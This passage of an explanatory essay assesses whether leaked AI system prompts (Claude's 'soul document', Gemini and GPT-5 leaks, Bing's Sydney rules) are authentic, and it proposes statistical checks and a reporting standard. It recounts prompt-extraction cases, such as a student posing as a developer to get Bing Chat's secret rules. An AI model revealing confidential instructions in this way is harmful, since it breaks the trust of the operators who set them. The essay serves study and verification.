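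A reader can compare the extracted text with the constitution directly, but the constitution is a poor standard for scoring it. An Anthropic employee confirmed in the LessWrong discussion that the company had trained Opus 4.5 on an earlier version. Even if all 14,000 extracted tokens appeared in the constitution in the right order, text recall could be at most

$$\frac{14{,}000}{35{,}000}=0.40$$

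A perfect copy of the earlier document would therefore fail the 90 per cent threshold that Zhang and colleagues use. Text precision is more useful here because additions to the constitution do not lower it, although copyediting and any passages that Anthropic deleted do.

Matches are much better evidence than mismatches. Anthropic published the constitution about two months after it released Opus 4.5, so the model can't have learned a shared sentence from the published version. A long sentence that appears in both texts was almost certainly in the earlier document too. If a sentence appears only in the extracted text, the model may have invented it, or Anthropic may have removed it.

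For example, in *Anthropic’s “Soul Overview” for Claude Has Leaked*, Tangermann quotes a passage from the extracted text which hopes that Claude will understand Anthropic's reasoning so well that "it could construct any rules we might come up with itself". The constitution words this idea differently. The shared idea is good evidence that the passage is genuine, but the wording could differ because an editor revised it or the model made a mistake.

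A more serious dispute concerns a passage about sexual content. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that Opus 4.5's version lets operators enable explicitly sexual material, which Anthropic's terms of service prohibit. The commenter concluded that the model had a false memory and suggested that it may have come from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful replies. If the model drew on its memory of the document during that stage, training would have adjusted the memory whenever a change led to better scores.

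This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. Alternatively, an early draft could have conflicted with the company's terms, and Anthropic could have corrected it before publication. If the commenter is right, repeating the extraction would not reveal the error. Training would have changed the stored text, so every attempt could return the same false passage inside a mostly genuine document. The commenter asked to see the version that Anthropic used for Opus 4.5, because comparing it with the extracted text would show whether the explanation is right.

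### Why stable wording could not identify the source

The model had memorised the soul document in training, so the text was genuine even though it didn't come from a system prompt. A simple division into genuine prompts and confabulations leaves out this case. An extracted text may have been copied from the context, recalled from training, or composed during the reply.

Agreement across attempts helps with only part of this. Suppose someone initially considers the three sources equally likely, and that the chance of getting a stable text is 90 per cent from the context, 90 per cent from memory and 1 per cent from composition. After seeing a stable text, the probabilities are:

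| Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | 33% | 49.7% |
| Text memorised in training | 33% | 49.7% |
| Text composed during the reply | 33% | 0.6% |

The figures are invented, but the result holds whenever copying and reciting are about equally stable. More repetitions would make composition even less likely but leave copying and reciting about equally likely. Weiss's prefilling test has the same limit, because a model could continue each passage whether it had the whole document hidden in its context or had memorised it in training.

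An operator can change a system prompt overnight, but a memorised document stays with the model until the developer trains the model further or replaces it. Opus 4.5 could still recite the soul document after Anthropic had published the longer constitution, but that would not mean the company was still using the old text to train new models.

### Separating the context from training

One approach is to change the product and the model separately. The context depends on the product, while memorised text belongs to the model.

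| Change | If the text is in the context | If the model memorised it |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different product | The text should disappear | The text should remain |
| Different model, same product | The text should remain | The text should disappear, unless both models learned it |
| Same model with a verified empty context | The model has nothing to copy | The model can still recite the text, given a suitable cue |

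On the available evidence, the soul document fits the last column. Weiss got text from it in Anthropic's app and then through the API, where the published app prompt would not normally be present. Unlike a researcher using an open-weight model, he could not verify that the API's context was empty.

Length is another check. Willison notes that the constitution is more than ten times as long as the published system prompt for Opus 4.5, which puts that prompt at roughly 3,500 tokens or less. The soul document is about four times as long as the published prompt, so it can't be part of it. It could still have been in an unpublished part, which can be thousands of tokens long. A token count from the API would be more useful, because the document's 14,000 tokens would be obvious if the service counts hidden text.

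The way a text varies between extractions can also suggest whether the model memorized it in training or is copying it from its context. A model has equal access to every sentence in its context, but it can memorize some passages from training better than others. In the soul document, the end of the first sentence varied while the rest of the paragraph usually stayed the same, as one would expect from uneven memory. This is weak evidence, because a model can also paraphrase part of a prompt in its context.

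With an open-weight model, a researcher could measure the strength of the memory. If $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the tokens of a passage, the average log-probability with no other text in the context is

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A value close to 0 means the model gives nearly every next token a high probability. Common phrases will also score well, so the researcher should compare the passage with newly written text in the same style, and with the same passage in a model that wasn't trained on it. For a closed model, Weiss's parallel completions are a rough substitute, because the share of completions that agree estimates the model's probability for those words.

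A developer can also put a copy of the memorised text into the system prompt, with a few unusual words changed, and then run an extraction. If the reply contains the changed words, the model copied at least those passages from its context. If it contains the original words, the model probably recited them from memory. This would show which source prevails when both are available, though a reply might mix the two.

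These tests are easiest to interpret before a text becomes public. Weiss expected future Claude models to know about the soul document. A later model could have learned it from the web or, in a product with web search, copied it from the search results. Even a word-for-word match in a new extraction would then confirm only that the published copy exists.

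## How unverified leaks come to be treated as authentic

The person who obtains a candidate prompt usually knows how they got it and often doubts that it is genuine. Other people then copy the text without mentioning how it was obtained or the doubts about it. After a few copies, readers find a "leaked system prompt" with no sign of where it came from.

### From a chat to an aggregator

On 21 May 2026, a GitHub user posted a long text that Gemini had returned, under the title *Gemini System Prompt* (mkaramuk, 2026). The post didn't explain how the user had obtained it, so readers on Hacker News asked. According to frontpage's copy of the discussion, mkaramuk had connected YouTube Music to Gemini and asked about playlists. Gemini returned the text, then explained that it couldn't list the playlists. mkaramuk answered "yeah, just assumed it is" when a reader objected that there was no evidence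 the prompt was real.

mkaramuk also suspected that the text was incomplete, and had copied only the part that looked like a system prompt. These admissions are missing from *Gemini AI Assistant System Prompt*, an aggregator's summary that simply describes the post as containing Gemini's system prompt.

The layout changed too. The text lost its line breaks when mkaramuk copied it by hand, but jorisw, a commenter on GitHub, thought Google stored it as an unbroken block. jorisw and another commenter then posted versions with line breaks they had added themselves, and a third person reposted the block unchanged. The page now held four copies of a single reply, and someone who found the tidiest copy could easily mistake its layout for Google's.

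Some readers dismissed the text as quickly as others accepted it. One called it a hallucination because it had no safety rules. That is a poor argument, because Google could handle safety in training or with separate filters, and a model inventing a prompt might well include safety rules.

There is better evidence in the text's favour. *Accidentally Uncovering the Gemini Flash 3 System Prompt* reproduces a reply that Gemini 3 Flash gave to a question about a differential equation. After a garbled request for a web search, the reply continued with instructions, starting in the middle of a sentence, and then answered the question. The two texts compare as follows:

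| Passage | Gemini 3 Flash reply | mkaramuk's text |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of when not to use mathematical formatting | Last part of the sentence only | Whole sentence, with the same ending |
| Daily limits on images and videos | Present | Missing |
| Descriptions of seven formatting tools | Present | Same words |
| Advice on ending a reply | Offer a next step whenever relevant | Leave out follow-up questions in many cases |
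| Rule against revealing the instructions | Present | Same words |
| Rules on using personal data | Missing | Long and detailed |

The two texts describe seven formatting tools in the same words, which is unlikely if they were invented separately. Neither user seems to have asked for a prompt, so the wording of a request probably didn't lead the model to write one. The shared passages are therefore probably genuine, although a model that had memorized a leaked copy could also produce them.

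The rules on personal data have no such support. They fit a chat with a connected music account, but the model might also have made them up in response to the question. mkaramuk was probably right about much of the text but had no good reason to believe it.

Four days later Coxxs (2026) posted a different text, which introduces Gemini as "a personal AI collaborator" instead of a helpful assistant. Both texts could be genuine if they come from different versions or features, but they appear to contradict each other when both are labeled "the Gemini prompt."

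### Leak collections

Enthusiasts gather unverified leaks in public collections. SkillsIndex's *system_prompts_leaks* lists one, maintained by asgeirtj on GitHub, with 41,400 stars (a kind of bookmark) and 6,900 forks (copies that other users can change). These counts reflect how many people find the collection useful, but they don't measure whether those people have checked it. If the maintainer corrects a prompt, a fork can still contain the old text.

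Mintlify's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which documents the collection, recommends it for understanding what instructions models are "actually following". A candidate prompt is useful for this only if it is genuine and current.

SourcePulse's *leaked-system-prompts by jujumilk3*, a summary of another collection, is more careful, warning that nobody has verified that the prompts are authentic or still apply. But a warning about a whole collection doesn't help a reader decide which prompts to trust, and it is easily lost when someone copies a single file.

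Marketing can remove any remaining doubt. Wild and Free Tools' *System Prompt Leaks*, a guide that promotes a prompt generator, claims that leaks show "the exact wording" that AI companies use. Such generators may also make verification harder, because later models could learn from their output to invent more convincing system prompts.

*Gemini System Prompt Extraction*, a forum post, calls a reply from December 2025 a "single, real prompt leak" and uses it as the starting point for a proposed safety system. The post gives the reply's time to within about an hour, but not the model version. It describes the interface as a chat front end connected with Grok and X that called Gemini in the background. If that is right, the instructions might have come from the front end's operator instead of Google.

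### Two GPT-5 prompts in one week

On 12 August 2025, the news site Dataconomy covered an alleged ChatGPT system prompt in *Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak* (Çıtak, 2025). A Reddit user claimed to have the exact prompt, which had appeared on GitHub a day earlier. The text identified the model as GPT-5, gave its knowledge cutoff as June 2024, and banned seven phrases, including "Would you like me to". Hacker News users questioned whether anyone could reproduce it. Some suggested that it might be a decoy or a canary, a marked text that a company plants to trace leaks.

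Çıtak notes that OpenAI had not confirmed the text and that it could be partial, outdated or planted. But in the middle of the article, Çıtak writes that "the leaked commands" give "considerable insight" into what ChatGPT may do. A reader who quotes only that passage will cite the prompt as authentic.

A TechBriefly report makes nearly the same points in nearly the same order and uses the same seven phrases. Neither report describes an attempt to extract the prompt. The two probably share a source, so together they are no better evidence than one.

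Both also repeat the weak objection that a single fixed prompt would contradict OpenAI's launch materials, which described GPT-5 as a system that routes each request to a suitable model. Each of those models could still receive a system prompt, so routing is a reason to doubt that the leaked text covers all of them, but not a reason to doubt that it is genuine.

Three days later Willison published his post on GPT-5's hidden prompt. In the heading he claims only that such a prompt exists, which his date test supports, and he marks the longer text that Tommy Hughes extracted as unconfirmed.

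The two leaks are easy to confuse because both circulated as GPT-5's system prompt in the same week. The Reddit text was supposed to come from ChatGPT, while Hughes's text describes an assistant that people use through the API and whose output may need to be read by software. Willison's test therefore doesn't confirm the Reddit text.

### What Microsoft confirmed about Sydney

The best-known early leak came from Microsoft's Bing Chat. On 9 February 2023, Willison (2023) quoted some of the rules that Kevin Liu had obtained from it. They included the chat mode's name, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose that name.

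Some people suspected a hoax. Marvin von Hagen, another student, then obtained the instructions with a different request, posing as a developer, according to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft's Bing Chat AI Provides Prompt Secrets Following Simple Hack* (2023). This was good evidence that Liu had not made up the text. It was weaker evidence that the rules were in the prompt, because the model could have learned the name Sydney in training, and Bing Chat could search the web, where Liu's text was already circulating. By that Friday, Bing Chat seemed to have stopped revealing the rules, so others could no longer easily repeat the extraction.

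Microsoft confirmed that the rules were real and that Sydney was an internal code name for an earlier chat project, according to BGR, which cites The Verge. Caitlin Roulston, the company's director of communications, called the rules "part of an evolving list of controls". Her confirmation doesn't show that any particular copy was complete or accurately worded, and because the list was evolving, any copy would soon be out of date.

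A commenter on the LessWrong post *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* argued that the leaked versions of Sydney's prompt were incomplete and not fully real. The commenter cited a Microsoft product manager as saying that they left out the prompt's sample conversations, and suspected that Sydney had added some commands of its own. Someone else in the discussion had pointed out a sample exchange in a later leaked version.

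The product manager's remark is second-hand, but it is compatible with Microsoft's statement, since the company could confirm that the rules were real even if the copies lacked a large part of the prompt. The commenter went too far in concluding that the leaks were useless, because they could still help someone who only wants to know whether Microsoft gave Bing Chat a particular rule. Missing sample conversations could matter a great deal, though, to someone who wants to explain the chatbot's strange behaviour.

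### Leaks as research data

Mintlify's *Security Notice*, documentation for another large collection, presents the collection to researchers as "valuable data for understanding real-world AI systems". The data's suitability for that use depends on how the researchers check it.

The *AISPA* audit justified its use of collected prompts partly by comparing them with other collections, where about a quarter had close matches. Different people maintain those collections, but they may have copied some prompts from the same posts. The matches therefore support the prompts' authenticity only if someone can show that the matching prompts were extracted separately.

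If any of the unidentified reference texts in *Just Ask* was an earlier extraction, a high score against it would show only that the two extractions agreed.

Errors matter more for some research questions than for others. A few invented sentences make little difference to an estimate of how long commercial prompts are, but they could badly distort a count of prompts that contain rules about privacy or secrecy, because models tend to invent such rules.

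A researcher can check whether errors in leaked prompts affect a result by running the analysis twice, first on all the prompts and then only on those that a developer published or that someone read in a program's source code. If the results agree, the errors probably don't matter much. If they differ, the leaks may be wrong, or companies that publish their prompts may write them differently. Either way, the researcher should not present the combined figure as a finding about system prompts in general.

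### The usual grounds for trust

People who defend a leaked prompt usually recommend asking the model whether the text is right, checking that it makes sense, regenerating it, and searching the web for other copies. They sometimes add that a collector would have no reason to fake hundreds of prompts, which is probably true, but an honest collector can still publish a text that the model invented.

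Asking the model works badly if the question contains the answer, because the model may simply agree. Willison avoided this by asking GPT-5 about its verbosity setting without mentioning a number. If a model without that setting would have given the matching answer one time in five, the match is useful evidence for that line, with a likelihood ratio of at most 5.

It also helps to ask about rules that are certainly false. Suppose a model confirms 95 per cent of its real rules but also 80 per cent of rules that the questioner made up. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of

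$$\frac{0.95}{0.80}\approx 1.2$$

A ratio this close to 1 provides almost no evidence. If the questioner hadn't included made-up rules, they would have seen only that the model kept saying yes.

Coherence is even weaker evidence of authenticity, since models are good at writing coherent instructions. A user on Google's developer forum asked in *System instruction* whether Gemini had invented a set of rules or revealed real ones. The rules included an instruction to assume that most requests needed tools. This suited a version of Gemini connected to Google's apps, but a model that knew about those apps could have invented it.

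Real prompts can also contain odd instructions. mkaramuk's text includes an instruction for Gemini to "start with an empty context" before it replies, although the rules are in the context. A reader could take this for a model's mistake or careless writing by Google's staff.

The way a reply arrives can also make it seem authentic. *Did Gemini 2.5 accidentally leak its prompt to me?* (2025) reports that the model ran for a long time and returned several segments instead of one block. It leaves open whether the output was a hallucination, which is sensible because invented text can also be long and divided into sections.

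Regenerating the text is a stronger check, though it doesn't catch a consistent confabulation, a memorised document or a decoy. Willison went further with ChatGPT's study mode, a setting for students, by trying several approaches. Each gave the same result, and he wrote that he thought he had the real prompt. He also shared a transcript showing his request and the full reply.

Users can also check the rules about guiding students by sending the same requests with study mode switched off. If the rules disappear, they depend on the mode and are unlikely to be the model's general description of itself. The model could still be inventing rules to suit a study mode it has been told about, so it also matters whether different extraction approaches produce matching results.

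### When two copies count as one

Finding the same text on several websites is persuasive, but only separate extractions add evidence. Let $c$ be the chance that the second text comes from the first, whether a person copied it or a model found or learned it. Let $g$ be the chance that two separate extractions of a genuine prompt match, and $m$ the chance that two separate inventions match. The likelihood ratio for a match is

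$$\text{LR}=\frac{c+(1-c)\,g}{c+(1-c)\,m}$$

In a hypothetical example, separate extractions of a genuine prompt match 80 per cent of the time, while prompts the model invents separately match 0.1 per cent of the time.

| Chance that the second text comes from the first | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0% | 800 |
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 8.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 1.1 |

Even a one-in-ten chance that one leak was copied from another reduces a match between them from very strong evidence of a genuine prompt to moderate evidence. A long word-for-word match makes it less likely that the texts were invented separately, but it doesn't make copying less likely, because copying produces a perfect match as easily as a genuine prompt does.

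Copying can go unnoticed. A contributor may take a prompt from another collection without citing the source. Someone may also run a new extraction in good faith and get back the posted leak, because the model learned it in training or found it on the web.

Small formatting errors can reveal a shared origin. In mkaramuk's text, the lost line breaks left "guidelines:I." run together. If a copy elsewhere has the same defect, it almost certainly comes from that post. A copy without the defect could still come from the post, because someone may have tidied it, as the commenters on GitHub did.

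A match between two people's extracted texts is the strongest evidence when both obtained them before either text was public. Two people who plan to check each other can arrange this by saving their complete replies separately and exchanging them only when both have finished. The model could still give both of them the same made-up text, so they would also need a control.

### Why many leaks deserve some trust

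Leaks have proved genuine more often than a sceptic would expect. Microsoft confirmed that the Sydney rules were genuine, and Claude Code's leaked source code matched most of what researchers had extracted. Even the soul document, which seemed like it might be a hallucination, was based on a real text.

Some leaks don't rely on a model's account at all. The Decoder's *Waymo's leaked system prompt reveals a 1200 line rulebook* covers instructions for a Gemini assistant in Waymo's driverless cars, which Jane Manchun Wong found in the company's app code. The remaining doubt is whether the assistant in the cars uses that version. Headlines use "leak" both for prompts found in code and for a chatbot's reply, although a prompt found in code is much better evidence.

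This record doesn't show what share of all leaks are genuine, because companies and independent researchers mostly check leaks from well-known products, which are also the most likely to have long system prompts. The record may not apply to a text from a small application, or from an open-weight model that may have no system prompt at all.

A company's silence says little about whether a leaked prompt is genuine. The company may stay silent about a genuine prompt to avoid drawing attention to it, and about a false one because correcting it would invite questions about the real text. If companies comment publicly on 5 per cent of genuine leaks and 5 per cent of false ones, the likelihood ratio for silence is 0.95/0.95, or 1. The lack of a confirmation by 12 August 2025 is therefore not evidence for or against the authenticity of the alleged GPT-5 prompt.

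### What a leak report should state

Readers can judge a leaked prompt much better if the person who posts it records the following:

- The product and the features in use, including any connected apps, web search and saved preferences. mkaramuk's text makes more sense once readers know about YouTube Music.
- The version of the model, or a plain statement that it is unknown.
- The date and time of each extraction, because the prompt may change the next day.
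- The sessions: which replies came from new conversations, which from the same one, and how many accounts took part.
- The number of attempts, including refusals and replies that disagreed. Seven matching replies out of ten mean something different from seven out of a hundred.
- The raw outputs, with their original line breaks and whatever came before and after the supposed prompt.
- The controls: an empty-prompt run if possible, or else the same requests with a feature switched off.
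- Outside checks, such as a published prompt, source code or a detail newer than the training data, with a note of which sentences each check supports.

The exact requests belong in the record too, although someone who worries about misuse can give them to a reviewer instead of publishing them. For the library's chatbot, a report might read:

> This text came from the chat assistant on Marlow Street Library's website, with web search off. The model is unknown, so there was no empty-prompt control. Four differently worded requests were tried across twenty new conversations from two accounts on 12 May. Seventeen replies contained the same five sentences and three were refusals. All replies are attached. The Friday closing time in the text matches a sign at the entrance, but it is also on the library's website, so the model could have learned it there. Nobody at the library has confirmed the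 text. Its content is probably genuine, but its exact wording has not been established.

Anyone who adds the prompt to a collection should put this statement in the same file, so that the two stay together when someone else copies the file.
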